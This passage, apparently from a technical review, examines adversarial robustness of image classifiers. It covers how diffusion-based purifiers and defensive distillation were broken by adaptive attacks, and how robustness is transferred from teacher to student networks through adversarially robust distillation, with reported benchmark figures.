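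The attack adds a change to the picture and passes the result through a series of filters. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights can differ from pixel to pixel. The attacker optimises the change and all the weights together to fool the purifier and classifier. The attack limits LPIPS distance instead of ℓ∞ distance. LPIPS measures visual difference by comparing how a trained network responds to the original and altered pictures. Whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds 0.05, a penalty pushes it back down, and the attack discards any result that ends above the limit.

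Even under majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% with all three classifiers tested. On CIFAR-10, where the defender voted over 128 copies, it fell to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. GDMP's accuracy never exceeded 0.39%.

These figures come from a different threat model, so they can't be compared with the 39.45%. They also depend on the claim that people don't notice LPIPS changes below 0.05, which Kassis and colleagues take from earlier work. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* notes that the attack has no ℓ∞ limit and rates it as less effective than the paper's own attack at the same LPIPS limit. An adversarially trained network behind DiffPure kept only 0.78%, so the weakness isn't specific to ordinary classifiers.

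The result still weakens the case for purification more than the case for adversarial training, because DiffPure's main claimed advantage was resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

### Randomness or projection

Researchers disagree about why purifiers protect at all. In the original account, purification projects an attacked picture back onto the set of natural ones. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for this from Xiao and colleagues. With a perfect diffusion model, the probability that an input $x$ comes out as the picture $z$ is proportional to

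$$p(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the density of natural pictures and σ the noise level on the scale used for smoothing. The output should therefore be natural and close to the input.

Yiming Liu and colleagues argue that randomness protects the classifier instead, because it keeps the attacker from finding the classifier's weak points. The earlier comparisons of random with deterministic denoising only partly support this, since most of the advantage of random denoising disappeared under Lee and Kim's stronger attack. Yiming Liu and colleagues reported robustness of 56.3% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as successful if any of 20 purified copies of the final picture failed. Kassis and colleagues repeated this test with corrected gradients and got 30.9%. However, Kassis and colleagues also attribute the robustness that remains under majority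 voting to randomness.

If randomness only makes the attacker's gradients noisy, it is gradient masking, and more averaging will defeat it. Randomness gives lasting protection if each small change to the input affects only a few of the possible outcomes, because a vote over many draws is then hard to overturn, as in randomized smoothing. Kassis and colleagues gave both the attacker and the defender 128 copies instead of ten, so the attacker had better gradients and the defender a larger vote, and DiffPure became more robust. This suggests some of the protection is real. But a larger vote also leaves less room for lucky successes during the attacker's search, so part of the increase may come from how successes are counted.

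Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers keep part of their random behaviour private. The transfer experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) make this look unpromising. The researchers computed attacks through one public diffusion purifier, without using gradients or outputs from the eight other purifiers they then tested. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Three of the eight targets were simple filters or JPEG compression, and the attacker knew the classifier, which was the same throughout. But the other five were diffusion purifiers, and noise in their gradients could not have protected them because the attack never used those gradients.

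### Newer purifiers

MimicDiffusion, from 2024, generates a new image from pure noise, guided by the input. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, higher than many classifiers' clean accuracy under purification. Because the input affects the output only through guidance, an attack that ignored the guidance had no meaningful gradient to follow. Computing the correct gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. With these included, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 copies, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure. MimicDiffusion was weaker than DiffPure and had looked stronger only because the original test was faulty.

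*NADD* (2026) takes the opposite approach to guidance. It adds much more noise than DiffPure, before and during denoising, and corrects the picture along the way so that it ends up inside a ring around the original. The ring's outer edge keeps the content recognisable, and its inner edge stops the purifier from returning a picture so close to an attacked input that the attack survives. NADD uses a more efficient kind of diffusion model. With 29 denoising steps on ImageNet, it takes 1.08 seconds per picture on an H100 graphics card, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier.

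NADD's reported robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the best earlier result in its comparison. That figure may be too high, since AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by 17 points in Lee and Kim's tests. NADD's small number of steps also makes exact gradients practical to compute, and *NADD* lists PGD with EOT and BPDA among its benchmark attacks. *NADD* conjectures that more noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. This would be gradient masking, although the paper denies relying on it. Neither Kassis and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested NADD, and the 2026 transfer attack did not target it. The most informative next test would use saved adversarial pictures, exact gradients and a vote over many copies.

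## Why defensive distillation failed

Unlike smoothing and purification, distillation adds no computation at prediction time. Defensive distillation was the first defence based on it. It stopped nearly every attack in its inventors' 2015 tests, but other researchers broke it within a year.

### Knowledge distillation and temperature

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer knowledge from a large teacher network to a small student network that takes less compute to run. The student trains on the teacher's class probabilities, called *soft labels*, which contain more information than the correct class alone. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The student can then learn which of those digits each 2 more closely resembles.

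Probabilities this small have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by raising the *temperature*. The network first computes a raw score, or *logit*, $z_i$ for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$F_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. If two classes have logits 5 apart, their probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at $T = 1$, but 56% and 44% at $T = 20$. Temperature changes how confident the network is, but not which class ranks highest. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and then makes its predictions at $T = 1$.

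On the MNIST test set, a small network made 146 errors when trained on ordinary labels alone and 74 when also trained on a larger network's soft labels at T = 20. The larger network made 67. Soft labels can therefore help a small network classify new images correctly, but none of these test images were adversarial.

### The defence and its first results

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the method but made the student the same size as the teacher, since they wanted robustness instead of a smaller network. Their procedure has four steps:

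1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and save its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to make predictions.

They had two main reasons to expect robustness. First, ordinary labels push a network towards complete confidence even on ambiguous pictures, and soft labels should reduce this kind of overfitting. Second, a high temperature should make the network less sensitive to its input. The effect of pixel $x_j$ on the probability of class $i$ is

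$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{F_i}{T}\sum_l F_l\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big),$$

which shrinks as $T$ grows if the logits stay the same. Papernot and colleagues expected the network's weights to retain this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they said that this needed further analysis.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot had helped develop. JSMA uses the gradients described above to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class and sets them to an extreme value. It repeats this until the network gives the wrong label or the attack has changed 112 values. They attacked 100 pictures from each dataset, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

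| Training | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of an MNIST picture that JSMA had to change rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. But JSMA stops at 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST picture, so this average probably mainly shows that the attack nearly always reached its limit.

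They argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

### How the gradient vanished

To fit the labels at T = 100, a network has to produce logits about 100 times as large as usual. They stay this large when the temperature returns to 1, so the argument about sensitivity doesn't hold, because it depends on the logits staying the same.

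Suppose there are two classes and an ordinary network gives the right one a logit 5 higher than the other. Let $g$ be the rate at which this gap changes as the attacker changes a pixel. A network that learns the same probabilities at temperature T = 100 needs a gap of 500, and that gap changes at rate $100g$.

| | Ordinary network, T = 1 | Distilled network in training, T = 100 | Distilled network in use, T = 1 |
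|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Gap divided by T | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Probability of the other class | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Gradient of the right class's probability | 0.0066*g* | 0.0066*g* | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶*g* |

The usual 32-bit format cannot hold positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the last column the computer stores both the other class's probability and the gradient as zero. JSMA therefore cannot identify which pixels matter.

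However, the picture is no harder to attack, because rescaling the logits doesn't change any decision. Any change to the picture that closes the gap of 5 also closes the gap of 500. A real distilled network is trained from scratch, so its decision boundary isn't in exactly the same place, but the larger logits don't move it away from the pictures.

Papernot and colleagues' own measurements show this effect. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images at T = 100, compared with eight without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother network. They also measured the network's average confidence in the right class, counting misclassified images as zero. At T = 20, this average was 81.06% and accuracy was 81.39%. The network was therefore almost completely certain whenever it was right, even though soft labels were supposed to prevent such overconfidence.

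The MNIST results also fit this explanation. The attack's success rate fell steeply up to about T = 20 and then levelled off. At T = 20 the gap of 5 becomes 100, and $e^{-100}$ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, near the smallest positive number the 32-bit format can represent.

### Two rounds of attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times as much. They then corrected JSMA by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restores the gradient. They also simplified its pixel selection by ranking single pixels instead of pairs.

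Against a distilled network, the corrected attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST pictures and changed 36.4 pixels on average (4.7% of the picture). Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed about 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The results still show that the original attack had failed for a superficial reason.

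Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three stronger attacks, one each for the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm and the number of changed pixels. For a target class $t$, the ℓ2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,0\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until the target class has the highest logit. The formula uses logits instead of probabilities, so the softmax can't flatten its gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the constant $c$ by 100, and the attack already tries many values of $c$.

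All three attacks succeeded on every picture, with and without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
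| ℓ∞ size | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, fooling the distilled network took ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes nearly twice as large as for the undistilled one. The larger ℓ∞ change is still only about 6/255, within the usual limit of 8/255. The increase could come from the soft labels or from ordinary variation between training runs.

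They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, but the networks did not become any more robust. The average length of the changes found by the ℓ2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature.

An attack that uses no gradients gives similar results. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final label. It starts from a picture that the network misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Distillation made the typical change found by the attack about 8% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 change still had an ℓ2 length of only about 0.2. *EAD* (2017), which introduced an attack that also penalises the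 sum of the absolute changes, reported 100% success against distilled networks on both datasets at several temperatures.

### What larger logits do not explain

Two of Carlini and Wagner's observations fit this account less well. They report that a version of JSMA that uses logits instead of probabilities also fails on distilled networks, although its gradients don't vanish. They attribute this to the attack giving too much weight to classes that have no chance of being predicted, and say that larger logits make this worse. But multiplying all the logits by the same number would not change how the attack ranks pixels, so distillation must also alter the logits in some other way.

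The other puzzle is that FGSM, the one-step attack, still fails when the logits are divided by $T$, which restores its gradient. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, but the failure doesn't mean that the network is robust. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, allowed FGSM to change each MNIST pixel by 0.3. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack needed only 0.25 on average even for the hardest target class, so FGSM missed adversarial examples within its budget.

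### The inventors' replies

Papernot and McDaniel published that FGSM test on 19 July 2016, days after the first refutation. FGSM's success rate fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to under 1.5% on a network distilled at T = 100. They presented this as further evidence for the defence and did not mention Carlini and Wagner's corrected attack.

Other papers by Papernot, McDaniel and their colleagues are more damaging to the defence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they trained an ordinary substitute network to imitate a distilled one, using only the labels the distilled network returned. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but the examples it produced on the substitute fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried. They attributed this to gradient masking, and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a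 common sign of it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) argues more generally that if a defence hides gradients but leaves the network's wrong predictions in place, attackers can get past it with examples made on another network.

By 2017 the inventors had conceded that attackers could evade the original defence. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network labels each training picture 20 times, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an extra *outlier* class for suspicious inputs. Its training labels split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, and the outlier share grows with the first network's uncertainty.

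The new labels give every other class a probability of zero, so they no longer contain information about which classes resemble each other, which was the original reason for using soft labels. The resulting method is closer to a detector for unusual inputs.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the new version only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence. The network correctly labelled or flagged a large share of the FGSM-type and JSMA examples with an ℓ2 length below 4, but it was still vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's attack at some settings. Attacks transferred from other networks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests less gradient masking than before. The new version seems to have had little influence. Five years later, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) described it without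 citing any independent test.

### Why an ordinary teacher cannot pass on robustness

Even without the numerical problem, defensive distillation had no good source of robustness. The teacher was an ordinary network, itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. Its soft labels were its predictions on the clean training images, and they contained very little information about how small changes to an image would alter those predictions.

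Papernot and colleagues' own analysis points to the same problem. They show that the training loss of the second network, the student, is lowest when its probabilities exactly match those of the first network, the teacher. A student that matched its teacher on every possible input would have all of the teacher's adversarial examples. In practice the match is imperfect, and Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is why the student behaved better under attack. But nothing in the training favors differences that make the student more robust. Distillation can transfer robustness only if the teacher is already robust and the student learns how the teacher behaves around each picture as well as on it.

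## How to transfer robustness from a teacher to a student

A student can learn from a robust teacher in two ways. In clean-image distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on unmodified training images. In adversarial distillation, the trainer attacks the student throughout its training, as in adversarial training, and teaches it to give the teacher's probabilities on the attacked images. Only clean-image distillation avoids adversarially training the student. Both methods usually need an adversarially trained teacher.

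### Clean-image distillation

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) ran the founding experiment on CIFAR-10. Their students were a ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. They also tested two WideResNet teachers, one of them trained with TRADES. This variant of adversarial training penalises any difference between a network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

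| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
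| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The ordinary teacher passed on no robustness, as the failure of defensive distillation would suggest. The robust ResNet-18 passed on 86% to 90% of its robust accuracy, even though its students never trained on adversarial images. The two WideResNets were more robust than the ResNet-18 but passed on much less.

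The students of the adversarially trained WideResNet had 8 points more clean accuracy than their teacher, so they weren't matching it closely. This is probably because the teacher's predictions on its training images were so confident that its soft labels differed little from ordinary ones. Another test by Goldblum and colleagues supports this explanation. When they gave the true label a weight of 1% in the loss, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 teacher's MobileNetV2 student fell from 38.2% to 28.4%, and at 5% it fell to 9.7%. Clean accuracy rose to 91.6%. The student probably learned to use fragile patterns that adversarial training had taught the teacher to ignore.

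A student can also match its teacher on every training picture and still differ from it on nearby inputs. Training the student on more inputs helps a little. Adding random flips and crops of the training pictures raised robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) got much worse results in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They distilled an adversarially trained seven-layer network into another of the same design on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the teacher had 42.48% accuracy and the student 0.52%. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% and the student 30.72%. They used a temperature of 1 and Goldblum and colleagues used 30, but in the 2019 tests, lowering the temperature to 1 reduced robust accuracy by only three points. The 2019 figures may also be too high, because they come from PGD alone. Whatever explains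 the difference, clean-image distillation isn't a dependable way to get a robust network.

### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' second method, *adversarially robust distillation* (ARD), attacks the student as it learns. If $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the class probabilities of teacher and student at temperature τ, the loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x+\delta)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(P_S(x),\,y\big).$$

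The KL divergence compares the teacher's output on the clean picture with the student's output on the attacked one. Ten steps of PGD against the current student produce the change δ, with each step raising the student's loss on the true label. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. The last term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture, and α sets the balance between this term and the KL term. Goldblum and colleagues dropped the last term on CIFAR-10 by setting α = 1, and used α = 0.93 for one student on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

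The teacher processes only clean images, so the trainer can compute its probabilities in advance. Giving the teacher adversarial images instead lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

With α = 1, ARD is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. Melis and colleagues prove this for a temperature of 1. For a given attack, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is

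$$P_S(x+\delta)_i-P_T(x)_i,$$

which is also the gradient of adversarial training with soft labels. The two kinds of label have different end points. With an ordinary label, the loss reaches zero only when the correct class's logit is infinitely far above the others, so training never stops pushing them apart. With a soft label, the best gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 5%, the student should stop at a gap of ln 18, or about 2.9.

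Most of the student's robustness comes from the attacks during its own training, and a good teacher adds a few points. When Goldblum and colleagues tested ARD with ordinary, non-robust teachers, the MobileNetV2 students still reached 44.6% and 42.5% robust accuracy. Adversarial training without a teacher gave 46.9%, and ARD with the TRADES WideResNet gave 50.4%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

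Some ARD students were more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 that learned from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 51.2%, while its teacher had 44.5%. But this teacher was weak, less robust than an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 with a fifth as many parameters. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.5% under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained without a teacher. Goldblum and colleagues gained only one point when they distilled MobileNetV2 into itself.

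### What later methods changed

RSLAD, which Zi and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes the true label from training completely. Its loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x+\delta)\big),$$

usually with λ = 5/6. The student has to match the teacher's clean answer on both versions of the picture. The attack also uses the soft label: PGD looks for the change that moves the student furthest from the teacher's answer, instead of the one that most increases the loss on the true label.

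Other methods vary how much training relies on the teacher and what the teacher contributes. IAD gives the teacher less weight on images where it seems unreliable under attack. AdaAD uses the teacher in the attack, searching for the altered image on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. IGDM indirectly passes on information about the teacher's gradients, so the student learns how the teacher's output changes around each image.

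CGARD, the method of Zhi Li and colleagues, searches for two altered versions of each picture within the same budget. One version, $x_S$, is an attack on the student. The other, $x_T$, is a version on which the teacher is at least as confident in the true label as on the clean picture. The search moves both at once to make the student's answer on $x_S$ as different as possible from the teacher's answer on $x_T$. The student then trains on

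$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x_T)\,\|\,P_S(x_S)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x_S)\,\|\,P_S(x_S)\big),$$

with α = 0.7. Either term alone gave 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the two together gave 52.5%. Finding $x_T$ first and then attacking the student gave 51.0%, so the joint search seems to matter more than the combined loss.

Takahashi and colleagues added a second, non-robust teacher for the clean images to try to recover some clean accuracy. In their best version, clean accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.25% to 84.02%, and accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed, from 51.81% to 51.89%. The second teacher helped only when the student had at least a quarter of the robust teacher's parameters.

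### Why a more robust teacher can give a worse student

Using the most robust network available as the teacher often works badly. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled fifteen public robust networks into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using six methods for each. Students of the most robust teacher, which had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged 43.2%, the third-worst result. The best result, an average of 51.9%, came from the second-weakest teacher, which had 56.9%. Five of the fifteen teachers produced students that did worse on average than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.5%.

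Earlier researchers had blamed the difference in size between teacher and student. The student's size does matter. In a test by Takahashi and colleagues with a single robust teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.3% for a student with 1 million parameters to 51.8% for one with 11 million. But the teacher's size explains much less. One teacher with 267 million parameters produced students that averaged 50.2%, while one with 36 million produced students that averaged 42.1%. Two teachers about as small as the student did no better than 46.7%.

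The bad teachers all produce students that show *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then falls. The table shows four teachers that Lee and Chung studied closely, using RSLAD as the distillation method. The decline is the drop in the student's PGD accuracy from its best point to the end of training.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's decline | Transferable examples |
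|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points | 98% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points | 68% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points | 20% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points | 15% |

The last column contains Lee and Chung's explanation. They take an attack built against the student, $\delta_S$, and apply it to the teacher. The example counts as *transferable* if

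$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,P_T(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,P_T(x+\delta_T)\big),$$

where $\delta_T$ is an attack built against the teacher. In other words, the student's attack has to move the teacher's answer closer to where the teacher's own attack would move it than to its clean answer. If the attack barely affects the teacher, the teacher stays almost certain of the true label. Its soft label then carries little more information than an ordinary one, and the student loses the protection against overfitting that soft labels are supposed to give.

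Correlations across fifteen teachers are weak evidence for this, since the teachers differ in many other ways. For example, the two teachers with the best students were trained with the same method. A more direct experiment kept one good teacher and gradually mixed the true label into its outputs. As the labels became more confident, students trained on different parts of the data disagreed more with each other on attacked pictures and overfitted more. This shows that overconfident labels can cause the problem, but it doesn't explain why some teachers are overconfident exactly where it does harm.

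### Examples that the student cannot learn

The same researchers, Lee and Chung (2026), proposed a deeper cause in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and took each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 MobileNetV2 networks failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training pictures. The count was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Lee and Chung call these pictures *robustly unlearnable* for that design. Since larger networks learned most of the pictures that MobileNetV2 could not, the main cause is probably the student's limited capacity rather than faulty pictures or labels.

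A large teacher may classify such a picture robustly and confidently, using a feature that the student cannot represent. Suppose that there are two classes and the student has no usable feature, so it gives each class 50%. If the teacher gives the right class nearly 100%, the gradient on the student's output is about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it stays large until that output changes. The student can change its output only by memorising accidental details of that particular picture. If the teacher also gives each class 50%, the gradient is zero, so training does not push the student to memorise those details.

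Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified model, a two-layer network trained on inputs made of patches, where one patch contains the useful feature and the rest contain random noise. The student can represent the feature in most inputs, but not in a few others. It learns the feature it can represent under either kind of teacher, and with the uncertain teacher its error on new attacked inputs tends to zero. With the confident teacher, the student also memorises noise that an attacker can exploit, and the error stays at about one half or more, even on inputs with the feature it has learned. The confident teacher's gradients are almost identical to those of adversarial training with ordinary labels, so the proof also offers an explanation for robust overfitting without a teacher.

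The proof assumes the student's blindness from the start, and during training it allows attacks only on the patch with the useful feature. It therefore shows that the mechanism is possible. The evidence that it operates in real networks comes from experiments. In one, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 pictures with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable pictures grew, both with adversarial training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher it stayed stable even at 20%, and the student never reached full accuracy on the attacked training pictures, as one would expect if it was not learning the unlearnable ones.

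The two explanations are compatible. Lee and Chung now treat the lack of transferable examples as a symptom and the confident labels on unlearnable pictures as the cause.

### How to choose a teacher

The 2026 paper gives a rule for picking a teacher before training any student on it:

1. Adversarially train one reference network and stop at its peak robust accuracy.
2. Collect the training pictures that it still misclassifies.
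3. Attack those pictures with ten steps of PGD and measure the entropy of each candidate teacher's probabilities, which is higher the more uncertain the teacher is.
4. Among the robust candidates, choose the one with the highest average entropy.

For ten classes, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0 for a certain answer to 2.30 for a uniform guess. Lee and Chung used five distillation methods to compare a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 to one with an entropy of 1.88. The students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. With either teacher, the best and worst methods differed by four to six points, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method.

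Some of this advantage would disappear if training stopped at each student's best point. The confident teacher's students lost an average of 7.2 points between that point and the end of training, and the uncertain teacher's students lost 0.5. If those losses are in PGD accuracy, as in the 2025 paper, keeping each student's best version would cut the PGD gap from about 12.5 points to about 6, which is still large.

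Transferability gives a similar rule, which favors teachers that attacks on the student can also affect. But Lee and Chung measured transferability on students they had already distilled, so it is less useful for choosing a teacher in advance. Their 2025 method, SAAD, instead tries to make a bad teacher usable. It weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the version altered to attack the student, so images on which the teacher stays certain hardly count. SAAD uses entropy instead of transferability because measuring transferability directly would require attacking the teacher as well.

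With the most robust teacher, SAAD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.3%, from 44.9% for the best earlier method. With a good teacher, it reached 52.7%, compared with 52.6% for IGDM, the method that SAAD builds on. SAAD therefore helps mainly when the teacher is bad, and choosing a good teacher works better. The gain doesn't seem to come from gradient masking, because a SAAD student kept 58.6% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 50.4% under the full AutoAttack. *CARD* (2026), a newer method, uses feedback from the student to adapt the teacher.

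### Distillation against adversarial training of the same network

Small networks end up less robust than large ones after adversarial training because their capacity is limited, which is the main argument for giving them a teacher. Zhi Li and colleagues compared adversarial training with distillation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, running all the methods themselves. As the teacher, they trained a WideResNet-34-10 with squeeze training, an improved form of adversarial training. It reached 84.8% clean accuracy and 54.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

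| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.5% | 48.0% | 80.0% | 45.1% |
| TRADES | 82.8% | 47.6% | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| Squeeze training | 83.4% | 50.0% | 80.1% | 47.1% |
| ARD | 83.3% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 48.7% |
| RSLAD | 83.0% | 51.5% | 83.1% | 50.3% |
| AdaAD | 84.3% | 52.0% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
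| CGARD | 83.0% | 52.5% | 82.2% | 50.9% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, CGARD gains 4.4 points on ResNet-18 and 5.8 on MobileNetV2, with slightly better clean accuracy. A fairer baseline is a network trained by the teacher's own method, squeeze training. Against that baseline, ARD gains nothing on ResNet-18, while CGARD gains 2.5 points there and 3.7 on the smaller MobileNetV2. The newest methods differ too little to rank with confidence, since CGARD leads AdaAD on ResNet-18 by 44 images out of 10,000.

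Extra training data may help a small network more than a teacher does. Two of the fifteen teachers in Lee and Chung's 2025 study were about the same size as a ResNet-18 student, and other researchers had adversarially trained them using generated images. These teachers had 58.5% and 55.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best of the study's 90 distilled ResNet-18 students had 53.5%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training, and finds that images from diffusion models make this training more effective. The distilled students trained only on the original images, so these results don't show whether a teacher would still help a student that also trained on generated images.

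### Training costs

Goldblum and colleagues timed the training of MobileNetV2 on one graphics card. The distilled students in the table learned from the TRADES WideResNet. Robust accuracy is again measured under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Hours | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.1 | 46.9% |
| ARD | 41.1 | 50.4% |
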